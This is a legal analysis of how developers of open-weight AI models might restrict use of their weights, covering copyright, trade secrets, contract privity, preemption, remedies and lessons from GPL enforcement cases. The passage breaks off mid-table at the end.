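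Weights may not qualify as a database, because a database must consist of independent items that keep their value when separated, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others. In response, the analysis cites a later ruling, on topographical maps, that defined databases broadly. The investment must also go into collecting existing material rather than creating new material, and developers' heavy spending on training goes into creating the weights. The analysis suggests that the weights represent information already present in the data, but this argument seems strained. Because only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, it would do little for most American or Chinese developers.

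Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, as it does other software, so a developer could try to enforce its use restrictions through that code. But many programs can load the same weights, so a user can switch to another. Henderson and Lemley expect that if a developer made its weights work only with its own software, others would write a compatible replacement. They think the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle* would allow this.

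### Other people's works inside the weights

Several courts have ruled on whether model weights infringe copyright, but the claims came from people whose works the developers had used for training. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in its favor on November 11, 2025. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, because simple requests produced long passages that could not be a coincidence. The court reasoned that a model contains a copy of the lyrics if someone can get them back out, even though it stores probabilities instead of text.

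The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in *GEMA v. Suno*, a case about an AI music generator and six musical works. Reed Smith (2026) reports that the court found infringing copies in the models on German servers and held that Suno's training in the United States infringed copyright. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work as numbers and lose some detail. When the court ruled, Suno could still appeal, and OpenAI's appeal was pending.

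The High Court in London had reached a different result on November 4, 2025, in a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted that the model learned statistical patterns and did not store its training images. The training dataset was about 220 terabytes and the weights were 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times smaller. The judge held that a model that had never contained a copy could not be an "infringing copy". *World Map Copyright Cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) listed the case as on appeal in February 2026.

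The Decoder describes the London ruling and the first Munich ruling as contradictory. Taylor Wessing more persuasively attributes the different outcomes mainly to the evidence. GEMA showed that the models could reproduce its members' lyrics. Getty offered no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of its pictures, although the London judge accepted that memorization can happen.

The U.S. Copyright Office takes a similar approach. It cites an image model that produced a nearly identical copy of a portrait from its training data when given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". The picture was not in the prompt, so it must have been in the weights in some form. The Office sees a strong argument that copying such weights also copies the memorized work, even when the person copying them had no part in the training. In one US case, a judge allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had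 only downloaded and used a trained model.

These rulings do not give developers a copyright in their weights, just as saving a JPEG of someone else's painting does not make a person the author of the protected work it contains. The German decisions do weaken one objection to protection, that a list of numbers cannot embody a creative work. A developer could in theory write its own text, train the model to memorize it and then claim that everyone who copies the weights copies that text. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to try this, because they are telling courts that their models don't store the works they learned from. If weights hold only learned patterns, as the London court found, developers will also find it harder to present them as a protected collection of the training data.

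Copyright may therefore give songwriters more power over an open-weight model than its developer has. If the Munich court's reasoning is upheld on appeal, GEMA could object to anyone in Germany copying a model that has memorized its members' songs, even if the developer's license allows it.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Trade-secret law avoids the problem of authorship because it protects information regardless of who or what produced it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a hosted model can easily meet this test.

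Published weights cannot be trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose a trade secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, and Meta's license imposes no such duty. A developer that shares weights only with selected partners or customers can preserve the secret by requiring confidentiality and adequate security. Weights inside a robot are more exposed because the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering. A buyer who extracts them may not have misappropriated anything, although the sales contract or the law against bypassing digital locks may still forbid the extraction.

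If someone steals the weights, the developer can sue the thief and anyone who acquires or uses them and knows, or has reason to know, that they were stolen. Courts can order these people to stop and award damages, which can be as much as tripled if the conduct was willful and malicious. Stealing trade secrets can also be a federal crime. A suit would be useful against a rival company that built a product on stolen weights, but not against an anonymous criminal or a foreign intelligence agency.

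The developer also has to act quickly, because a secret loses protection once it is widely known, even if a thief revealed it. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted code for unlocking DVDs, because the code had already spread so widely that it was no longer secret.

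## Who a contract binds, and what a court can order

Copyright in weights is doubtful, and publication ends trade-secret protection. A developer that wants to act against misuse of an open-weight model will therefore usually have to sue for breach of contract. Contract law does not require a human author, and a contract can forbid conduct that copyright law does not restrict, such as surveillance. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, a rule called privity.

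Suppose a developer publishes weights under terms like Llama's, which forbid certain kinds of surveillance and require anyone who shares the model to include the license. A startup accepts the terms, downloads the weights, and re-uploads them to another site under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses. A data broker that has never dealt with the developer downloads the startup's copy and uses it to guess from shopping records who is pregnant. The re-upload is realistic, since Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly repost models with the license terms changed or missing.

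To win against either company, the developer must show that the company agreed to the terms and broke them. The claim must also survive preemption, the rule that federal law displaces some state-law claims. The developer must also show a loss that a court can measure or an act that a court can forbid.

### Whether anyone agreed

US courts look at how a user came across the terms. Henderson and Lemley set out three categories from a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision. Courts enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must actively accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted somewhere on a site. "Sign-in wraps" fall in between, with a notice near a button saying that going ahead means accepting the terms.

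The startup is bound if it got the weights from Meta's official Llama page, because Meta makes people click to accept the license before downloading. A developer that instead publishes weights openly, with a license file in the same folder, would have to prove that someone at the startup knew about the file. That might be easy here, because a company that replaces a license has probably seen the one it removed.

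A large developer can easily get this step wrong, as two recent cases against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, show. Devin Rose sued xAI over automatic subscription renewals, and xAI tried to move the case to private arbitration under its terms of service. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration on October 22, 2026. The notice about the terms was at the very bottom of the sign-up page, well below the buttons, so Rose had no reason to read that far once he had clicked "Sign up with email". xAI also did not ask him to acknowledge the terms. The judge followed an August ruling on an identical screen, which found that xAI had failed to give reasonably conspicuous notice of a clause sending disputes to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas,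 Judge Says*.

Neither ruling concerned an acceptable-use policy. But xAI's terms incorporate its use policy, so a user who did not agree to the terms through that screen did not agree to the policy through it either. Requiring users to check a box accepting the terms would solve most of this problem.

Changes to the terms raise the question of agreement again. Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied 86 AI tools in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider change the terms at any time. In another case against xAI, over sexualized images, the company argued that three users of the social network X had accepted new terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The users' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which sign-up screen each user saw, and that one had joined in 2009 under terms that did not mention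 future revisions. The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED (*Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*) that courts treat updated terms inconsistently and that the design of the screen matters a great deal. An open-weight developer is in a weaker position than xAI, because someone who has already downloaded a model may never return to see a notice.

### The stranger

The data broker accepted the Apache 2.0 license from the startup but accepted no terms from the developer. Because the broker is not a party to the developer's contract, the developer cannot sue it for breach.

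Courts have sometimes enforced a software license against later users of the same copy. According to Henderson and Lemley, these cases generally involve terms that come with the copy and appear to each new user. If the startup had left the developer's license in place, the developer could argue that the broker accepted it by using the model. But if anyone passes the model on without the license, the developer can lose that argument against everyone who later receives that copy.

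The developer could write to the broker about the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held a company to terms it knew about while it kept taking data from the other party's computers. But the broker already has the weights and needs nothing more from the developer, so it can ignore the letter. Meta had a similar problem when it sued Bright Data, a data-collection company, for scraping Facebook and Instagram. Meta lost its contract claim in January 2024 because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in to an account subject to the terms.

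A developer can bring some claims without having a contract with the defendant. A person who knowingly induces someone else to break a contract can be liable for interference. That might cover a broker that paid the startup to remove the license, but not one that merely found the upload. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is unlikely to help. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't violate it merely by misusing material they are allowed to access. Henderson and Lemley think the ruling also protects someone who strips a model's safeguards, since the developer has already handed over the whole file.

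The table shows who could sue whom in the example.

| Claimant and defendant | Possible ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer against startup | Breach of the license the startup accepted | Preemption, and proof of loss |
| Developer against broker | Copyright, or interference with the startup's contract | Doubtful copyright; the broker induced nothing |
| Startup against broker | Breach of Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 allows the use |
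| Broker against startup | The startup offered rights it could not give | Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty of title |
| People profiled against broker | Privacy or consumer-protection law | They have to find out about the profiling |

Henderson and Lemley prefer that legislatures and courts restrict harmful uses directly, because a statute also covers people who never accepted a license.

### When copyright law displaces the contract

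State law governs contracts, but section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even when copyright does not protect the material, because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and companies could undo that choice by recreating the missing protection by contract. Most courts ask whether a claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement, but they disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as one.

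*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for enforcing contracts. ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM, with a license in the box that limited the consumer version to noncommercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. Copyright does not protect telephone listings, but the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the license. It reasoned that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, because the contract restricts only its parties while copyright restricts everyone. Many courts have followed this decision, under which the developer's claim against the startup would survive.

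The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of using an intermediary to copy the transcriptions and then showing them in search results, in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the owners for the right to display them. The court rejected the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law already governs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, leaving the appeals courts divided.

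Judge William Alsup took a different route in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The social network's terms forbade scraping, and X sued Bright Data for copying public posts and selling them. Instead of comparing the claim with copyright element by element, Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, an approach called conflict preemption. He found three obstructions:

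1. The users own their posts, and X's terms interfered with their right to decide who may copy them.
2. The terms left no room for fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.
3. The terms locked up facts, such as lists of followers, that copyright law leaves to the public.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge Alsup distinguished mass terms that affect hundreds of millions of people from a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate. The guest post *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* on Eric Goldman's blog describes the case as one of very few to apply conflict preemption to a website's terms. No appeals court appears to have reviewed the decision, so other judges are free to reject it.

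In November 2024 Alsup let part of X's case go ahead. X now alleged that scrapers used fake accounts to reach pages behind the login and overloaded its servers. Alsup allowed the contract claims about improper access but again rejected those about copying and selling data. He compared X to a historian who compiles facts and quotations. The historian may have a claim against someone who breaks in to read the manuscript, but not against someone who only reuses the facts.

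These cases make the license difficult to enforce against either the startup or the broker. The startup agreed to the license but breached it by distributing copies on the wrong terms. Because copyright covers distribution, a court that follows *ML Genius* could well dismiss the claim. The broker's surveillance is further from what copyright covers, but the broker never agreed to any terms.

The developer could argue that section 301 does not apply because machine-made weights fall outside the subject matter of copyright. No court has directly decided whether the section covers machine-made works. Henderson and Lemley expect the argument to fail because Congress meant the section to cover even works too unoriginal for copyright protection. Their reading seems more consistent with the statute's purpose, although at least one appeals court has allowed a claim over uncopyrightable ideas to proceed.

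### Surveillance bans and bans on competing models

Suppose the startup had kept the model to itself and carried out the surveillance. Henderson and Lemley think the developer would then have a better chance of enforcing its restriction on surveillance than of enforcing a ban on training competing models.

A ban on training other models with a model's outputs closely resembles the terms in *ML Genius*, because the developer wants to control how other people copy and build on outputs it does not own. All three of Alsup's objections also apply in some form, particularly when the developer tells users that they own what the model produces. For separate reasons, courts dislike agreements not to compete, and California makes most such agreements with employees void. Henderson and Lemley add that developers look hypocritical when they defend their own training on other people's work as fair use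 but forbid others to train on their models' outputs.

A surveillance ban concerns the purpose and effect of a use, so a court could more easily find an extra element beyond those of a copyright claim. The ban also protects people outside the contract. Alsup said that copyright law would not automatically displace state privacy laws, and Henderson and Lemley would treat genuine bans on harmful use similarly. They are less confident about terms closer to copying, such as a rule against infringing other people's copyrights.

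A court is likely to examine the motives of a developer that sues on safety grounds. X told Judge Alsup that its terms protected users' privacy and kept data away from bad actors. He answered that X's claims did not seek relief for those interests and that X was happy to allow copying "so long as it gets paid". A court could respond similarly to a developer that sells exemptions from its own surveillance ban.

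Payment terms have fared better in court than bans on competition. Even courts that readily displace contracts have often enforced promises to pay, though Henderson and Lemley are less sure about the Second Circuit. This would help Moonshot enforce its Kimi K3 license, at least if a large host signed the separate agreement and then failed to pay.

### What a court can order

Contract damages cover only the loss that a breach caused, and a developer that gave its weights away would have received no money from the startup even if the startup had kept to the contract. The people whose pregnancies the broker guessed suffered the harm, and the developer cannot collect damages on their behalf. The developer could claim harm to its reputation, but it would have to show how much business it lost and that this upload caused the loss.

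X's case against Bright Data shows what a court will count as a loss. Alsup first dismissed the claims about access, partly because X had not alleged real damage. X then alleged that scraping forced it to buy 10 to 20% more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year, and that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid X for the data. Those allegations were enough for the claims to proceed. A company that hosts a model could allege similar losses. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computer has no server costs to claim, although Moonshot could point to the fee that a cloud company should have paid.

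The parties can agree in advance on a sum payable for a breach, known as liquidated damages. This helps when they expect a breach to cause a loss that would be hard to calculate. US courts generally enforce the sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss when the parties made the contract, but not if it is a penalty. A clause that charges $10 million for any misuse of a free model would probably look like a penalty. A smaller sum in a negotiated contract, tied to a particular breach such as leaking the weights, would be more likely to be enforced and would give the customer a financial reason to comply.

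An indemnity like the one in Llama's license can also give the developer a specific sum to claim when the harm is otherwise hard to measure. If the people profiled by the broker sued the developer, the developer could try to recover its legal costs from the startup. This depends on someone suing the developer first, and on the startup having money.

When money is not an adequate remedy, a court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Difficulty in proving damages helps the developer show that money is inadequate. A judge could order the startup to take down its upload and, if it refused, hold it in contempt and fine it. A judge could also order the startup to carry out a promise, such as restoring the license. This remedy is called specific performance, and *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes it as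 rare even in contract cases.

Such an order would not bind the broker, which acted independently, or delete the copies that other people had already downloaded. An injunction is most useful when the developer acts quickly against a company that wants to stay in business and controls the only copy.

### Restrictions on sold machines

US law treats the sale of a physical object, such as a robot or a chip, differently from a license. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them only once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost. The Court held that a sale exhausts the seller's patent rights in the item, whatever restrictions the seller attaches and wherever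 the sale takes place.

Lexmark could still sue customers who had broken their promise, but it had no contract with the refillers. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars, saying it would struggle if the maker of any part could sue the shop over it. Copyright law has had a similar rule since *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), in which a publisher printed a minimum price inside a novel and failed to stop a department store from selling it for less.

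A servitude is a restriction that follows property from owner to owner. Courts enforce many servitudes on land, where a buyer can check public records before paying, but have generally refused to enforce them on goods. Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008), which Henderson and Lemley cite, applies the old concerns about servitudes to software licenses. One concern is that later owners would have to find out about restrictions they never negotiated. The same concern applies to someone who buys a used robot at an auction.

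Suppose the buyer of a Spot robot sells it to someone who mounts a rifle on it. Boston Dynamics cannot use its patents to control how the second owner uses it, and the second owner has not agreed to the company's terms of sale. The company might have a claim against the first buyer if the resale itself broke the contract.

Sellers can keep more control in three ways:

- **Licensing the software.** Boston Dynamics only licenses the code that runs its robots. Its programmers wrote that code, so its copyright is much more secure than Meta's claim to Llama's weights. A second owner who runs the code without a license may infringe it. A court might resist the clause that ends the license after weapon use, because it turns a rule about conduct into a copyright claim, which is what worried the court in the World of Warcraft case.
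- **Leasing.** A company that leases out a robot still owns it, so there is no sale to exhaust its rights. It can end the lease after a breach and demand the machine back, but it may need a court's help to recover it.
- **Requiring a subscription.** If a machine depends on an online service, the seller can stop the service without going to court. This gives little control over a chip or robot that works fully offline.

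Licensing the software is less reliable in the European Union. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice treated a permanent software license for a one-time fee as a sale. The customer could therefore resell its copy even though the license forbade transfer. A robot maker that wants to control later owners in Europe has a reason to prefer leases or expiring software licenses.

All three methods work best against businesses that need support and expect to deal with the seller again. A criminal who steals a robot will not return it when the lease ends, and an army that can write its own control software may not need the seller's.

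### Whether developers sue

In 2025 Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although they had seen companies threaten to enforce such terms. One of their explanations is that many developers scrape the web themselves, so a developer that persuaded a court to enforce its terms would help websites whose terms forbid AI training. Losing could weaken the developer's terms against every other user. They suggest that similar reasoning may explain why Google has not sued the companies reported to be scraping YouTube.

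This explanation fits disputes between developers particularly well. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of violating its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. If Anthropic sued over its ban on training competing models, it would be relying on the kind of term Henderson and Lemley consider weakest. It might do better by suing over the fraudulent accounts, since Alsup allowed X's claims about improper access.

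The finding that no developer had sued is now out of date. On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, for allegedly using Grok to make sexual images of children and adults from ordinary photographs. According to KEYT, the complaint alleges that he broke the terms of service and the acceptable-use policy. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes it as apparently the first case by an AI company against a user over its system's output. Quartz (2026) cites Reuters, which more cautiously called it among the earliest.

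xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on Harwood using its service. It also relies on the indemnity in its terms. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that the company wants him to pay for lawsuits that his victims bring against it. This gives xAI a loss it can put a figure on, but Harwood may not be able to pay. Shifting the blame may be worth more to xAI than the money, because it faces several suits that hold it responsible for what Grok produces.

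The case was unusually easy to bring. Grok is a hosted model, so xAI could describe in its complaint how Grok refused Harwood's requests and how he kept rewording them. Police had already arrested him on related charges, so xAI did not have to identify an anonymous user. Even a host with these advantages seldom sues. The complaint says xAI suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse for child-abuse material.

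xAI has also sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, but not for misusing Grok. She had sued in New York over sexualized images of her, and Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI considers this a breach of terms that require her to sue in Texas. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms do not apply, because her complaint is about images created of her without her consent and not about her own use of the platform.

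No developer appears to have sued anyone for a forbidden use of downloaded weights. A developer that did would lack the kind of account records that xAI has against Harwood, and might have no contract to enforce if the defendant got the model from a third party.

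## How open-source licenses have been enforced

Programmers who give software away face many of the same obstacles as developers of open-weight models. Strangers copy the files, most of them pay nothing, and nobody signs a contract. Still, some programmers have been winning license cases since 2004.

Most of these cases involve the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the Free Software Foundation first published in 1989. It covers Linux, the operating system inside many routers, televisions and robots. Anyone may run, copy and change a GPL program, but a company that distributes it must pass on the same license and make the source code available, an arrangement programmers call copyleft. Under version 2, the company must either ship the source code with the product or include an offer to provide it (DLA Piper, 2026).

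Under version 2 of the GPL, recipients do not have to accept the license, but nothing else gives them permission to modify or distribute the program. An accused company gains little by arguing that the license is invalid, because it would then have had no right to ship the code. This reasoning works only if someone owns a copyright in the code. The GPL also lets people run the program for any purpose, so its enforcers have never had to find out what users do in private.

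A typical violator is a device maker that buys chips and software from a supplier, builds a router and sells it without the source code or an offer to provide it. Sometimes the maker never received the source code. An engineer who buys the router can extract its firmware and search it for text that identifies particular GPL programs.

### Copyright suits by programmers

BusyBox is a set of basic tools small enough to fit on cheap devices. In September 2007, two of its developers filed the first US lawsuit over the GPL, against Monsoon Multimedia, which sold equipment for watching television over a network. Monsoon settled in about six weeks, agreeing to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, notify earlier customers and pay an undisclosed sum. The developers also sued Xterasys, which settled in about a month, and Verizon, which had been distributing routers made by Actiontec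 (FOSS Force, 2025). The Verizon case settled in about three months.

In December 2009 a BusyBox developer and the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy sued 14 more companies, including Best Buy, Samsung and Westinghouse Digital Electronics. Westinghouse stopped defending itself, and in 2010 a federal judge ordered it to stop distributing BusyBox, pay $90,000 in damages plus legal fees, and surrender its remaining infringing televisions. But Westinghouse had already transferred its assets to pay its creditors, so the plaintiffs had little prospect of collecting the money.

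Harald Welte, who helped write the part of Linux that filters network traffic, had started enforcing the GPL earlier in Germany. Sitecom sold a wireless router containing his code without the source or the license text, and refused to sign a promise to stop. In April 2004 the Munich District Court issued a preliminary injunction, which it upheld the next month. In 2006 a Frankfurt court ordered D-Link to reimburse Welte's costs in a similar case, rejecting the company's argument that the GPL was unenforceable. By then Welte's project had resolved about a hundred violations, mostly out of court. German courts can issue injunctions quickly, which gives a company with a large stock of unsold routers a strong reason to settle.

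Even a genuine copyright owner can lose a case for lack of proof. Christoph Hellwig, another Linux developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in 2015 over code in its server software. The court dismissed his case the next year because he had not shown exactly which of his contributions VMware had used, and he lost his appeal in 2019. Thousands of people have written parts of Linux, so tracing one person's work through later changes can be difficult.

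### Claims for lost license fees

Artifex and Entr'Ouvert both sold commercial licenses for programs they also released under the GPL, which gave them a way to prove loss.

Artifex makes Ghostscript, software for processing PDF files. A customer can use it under the GPL or pay for a license that lets it keep its own code private. The South Korean company Hancom put Ghostscript into its office software without publishing its code or paying. Artifex sued in California in December 2016 for copyright infringement and breach of contract. Hancom argued that it had never signed anything, but it had stated publicly that it used Ghostscript under the GPL, and in April 2017 the judge allowed both claims to proceed. The judge also found that copyright law did not displace the contract claim, because a promise to publish source code goes beyond what copyright requires. The companies settled on confidential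 terms about a year after the suit began. The usual commercial fee was a possible measure of Artifex's damages, as a hosting fee might be for Moonshot.

Entr'Ouvert, a French software cooperative, took about thirteen years to win a GPL case against the telecom company Orange. Orange had used Entr'Ouvert's login software, Lasso, in a system for a French government website. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011, alleging that Orange had broken the GPL. In 2019 a Paris court rejected the copyright claim because it saw the dispute as one about a contract. A later ruling reached the same conclusion, but France's highest court reversed it in 2022. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found infringement and awarded Entr'Ouvert more than €600,000. The case took this long even though the copyright in Lasso was much clearer than any copyright in weights.

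### Vizio and the rights of buyers

Software Freedom Conservancy is now testing whether people who buy a device can enforce the GPL without owning the copyright. It began buying Vizio televisions in 2018, found GPL software in them and asked for the source code. Vizio tried six times to supply it, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*. heise online's *TV Software* reports that the code was always incomplete or impossible to compile. The Conservancy sued in a California court in October 2021, seeking the source code but no money.

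According to DLA Piper, copyright holders had brought every US case over version 2 of the GPL before the Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio. The Conservancy relies on contract law instead, arguing that television buyers are third-party beneficiaries, people outside a contract who can enforce it because its parties intended to benefit them. In California, the benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, and letting the outsider sue must fit what the parties reasonably expected. The Conservancy also argues that Vizio's televisions displayed an offer of source code, which it accepted by requesting the code.

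Vizio argued that copyright law preempted these claims and had the case moved to federal court. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* says the federal judge sent it back because the claim contained an "extra element" outside copyright. The state court then refused to end the case in December 2023. These decisions, like the one in *Artifex*, suggest that copyright law is less likely to preempt a promise to deliver something than a promise not to copy.

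On December 4, 2025, Judge Sandy Leal tentatively found that Vizio owed the Software Freedom Conservancy the source code, according to the Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). A tentative ruling shows only how a judge is leaning before a hearing. On December 23, Leal ruled for Vizio on a separate question, finding that version 2 of the GPL does not require a maker to give buyers everything they need to reinstall modified software and keep the television working properly. The Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never claimed such a right. It still expects Vizio to supply the installation scripts, but would accept that Vizio's own television app might stop working after a buyer changes the software.

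In February 2026 Leal decided that the case had to go to a jury, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The parties disagree about whether the GPL's authors meant for outsiders to enforce it. A reader comment on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, quotes a tentative ruling that mentions a public statement that only the copyright owner can sue over violations.

The trial has been delayed repeatedly. Kühn (2026) explains in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that the court postponed the January date because an older case needed more time. The next date was August 10, but Software Freedom Conservancy's case page later gave only "late 2026". The review of the year in the Conservancy's *Become a Sustainer Now!* describes the lawsuit as continuing and reports no verdict. More than five years after filing, the Conservancy appears to have neither a final judgment nor the complete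 source code.

A German buyer who sued the home-router maker AVM in 2023, with the Conservancy's support, got a faster result. AVM supplied the missing scripts before the court decided whether he was entitled to them. The Conservancy announced the outcome in January 2025.

If the Conservancy wins, buyers of other products could bring similar claims. *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) raises this possibility for cars, and the same argument could apply to robots that run Linux. A person harmed by a forbidden use of Llama might also claim to be a beneficiary of Meta's license, which is governed by California law. Unlike Meta, that person would have a loss of their own to prove. But the GPL gives recipients of a program a right to its source, while a use policy contains no direct promise to the public. Developers could also rule out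 such claims by stating in the license that nobody else may enforce it.

### Neo4j and the removable restriction

In May 2018, the database company Neo4j tried to add a restriction, the Commons Clause, to the existing open-source license for its Enterprise Edition. That license was the Affero GPL (AGPL), a version of the GPL that also covers some software people use over a network. According to a 2021 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the new terms barred people who had not paid from reselling the software commercially or selling certain support services.

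The AGPL has a clause that allows people who receive a program to remove any "further restriction" attached to it. John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, relied on this clause. He and others offered a version of Neo4j's software, called ONgDB, without the Commons Clause and advertised it as free and open source. Neo4j had sued PureThink in 2018, and the advertising became part of the case.

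The trial court held that the AGPL stops a licensee from adding restrictions but does not stop the copyright owner. According to the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, the court reasoned that "you" in the license means the licensee. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it upheld an order against the advertising, though Mitchell (2022) notes that the decision is not precedent. In 2024 the trial court ordered Suhy and his companies to pay $597,000.

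Suhy appealed. The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy argues in *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) that users may remove added restrictions even when the original licensor added them. The Free Software Foundation (2025), which wrote the AGPL, filed its own brief in March 2025. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal.

Both readings are plausible. Copyright owners can normally license their work on any terms they like, but the AGPL lets users remove further restrictions attached to the program they received, with no stated exception for restrictions added by the owner. A model developer can avoid the dispute by writing its own complete license, as Meta and BigCode did. If it instead attaches a list of forbidden uses to the AGPL, users may claim that the AGPL lets them delete the list.

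### Why some cases succeeded

The successful plaintiffs usually owned a clear copyright in human-written code. They could prove the breach by buying the product and examining it. The defendants were companies with known addresses, money and goods to sell, and they could comply by publishing files they already had or could get from a supplier. Hellwig failed to prove what he owned, and Westinghouse had too little money left for the damages order to be worth much.

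Most defendants could also comply with little harm to their businesses. Router makers did not depend on keeping the source code of BusyBox secret, and many seem to have violated the GPL through carelessness. By contrast, a surveillance company that obeyed a ban on surveillance would have to give up its product.

Even with these advantages, enforcers pursue only a small share of violations in court. In 2009, Kühn wrote of finding about one new company a day that violated the GPL. By the end of that year, the US lawsuits over BusyBox had targeted roughly twenty companies. Many other violators may have complied after a letter, so these figures don't show how many violations went unpunished.

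The Software Freedom Conservancy still does not normally search for violations, according to its *SFC's Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations* (2026), but it made an exception for the 3D printer maker Bambu Lab. Bambu had said publicly for four years that its printing software was a modified version of a competitor's AGPL program, but it combined that software with a networking library whose source it kept private. The Conservancy began investigating after Bambu demanded that a developer, Paweł Jarczak, take down a program that gave users another way to connect to their printers. It then recruited volunteers to reverse-engineer the library because it expected that to work faster than any lawsuit. An AI developer has no comparable way to fix the problem itself when someone uses its model for spying.

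### Licenses that forbid harm

A few programmers have tried to restrict what people do with their software. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularized the data format JSON, released code under the MIT license with an added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He did not define evil. Crockford later said that a lawyer for a large company, which he hinted was IBM, had asked for an exemption because the company could not be sure how its customers would use the code. He gave the company, its customers and its "minions" permission to use it for evil.

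Douglas Crockford's JSON license says "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." This restriction caused more trouble for organizations that were careful about license terms than for anyone planning harm. The Free Software Foundation classified the license as nonfree, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation stopped allowing its projects to add code under it. Developers switched to other JSON libraries. In 2022 the maintainers of Crockford's main Java library dropped the restriction and placed the code in the public domain.

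Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License in 2019, when programmers were protesting US immigration authorities' use of open-source tools. The license defines forbidden uses by reference to human rights standards, which gives a court a more specific standard to apply than a ban on "evil" uses. Projects that adopted it included VCR, a testing tool for the Ruby programming language. The Open Source Initiative said that the license did not meet its definition of open source, and large projects generally avoided it. A company would have found it easier to choose another tool than to review its customers' human rights records.

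The Anti-996 License came from a 2019 protest by Chinese programmers against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. It requires companies that use the software to follow local labor law and certain international labor standards. Dozens of projects adopted it, most of them small. The protest drew wide attention to the working hours, but the license gave programmers little power over large employers that could do without their code. In 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labor ministry declared such schedules illegal, regardless of what software an employer used.

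No court appears to have ruled on whether the restrictions on harmful conduct in any of these three licenses are enforceable. Violations would have been hard to detect, because a company's products seldom show its working hours or its customers' motives.

The table compares a typical GPL case with two kinds of restriction on published weights.

| What helped enforcement | GPL code in a router | Surveillance ban on weights | Hosting-fee term on weights |
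|---|---|---|---|
| Clear copyright | Usually, if the plaintiff can identify its code | No; ownership is doubtful, and surveillance need not infringe | Doubtful ownership, but hosting does involve copying |
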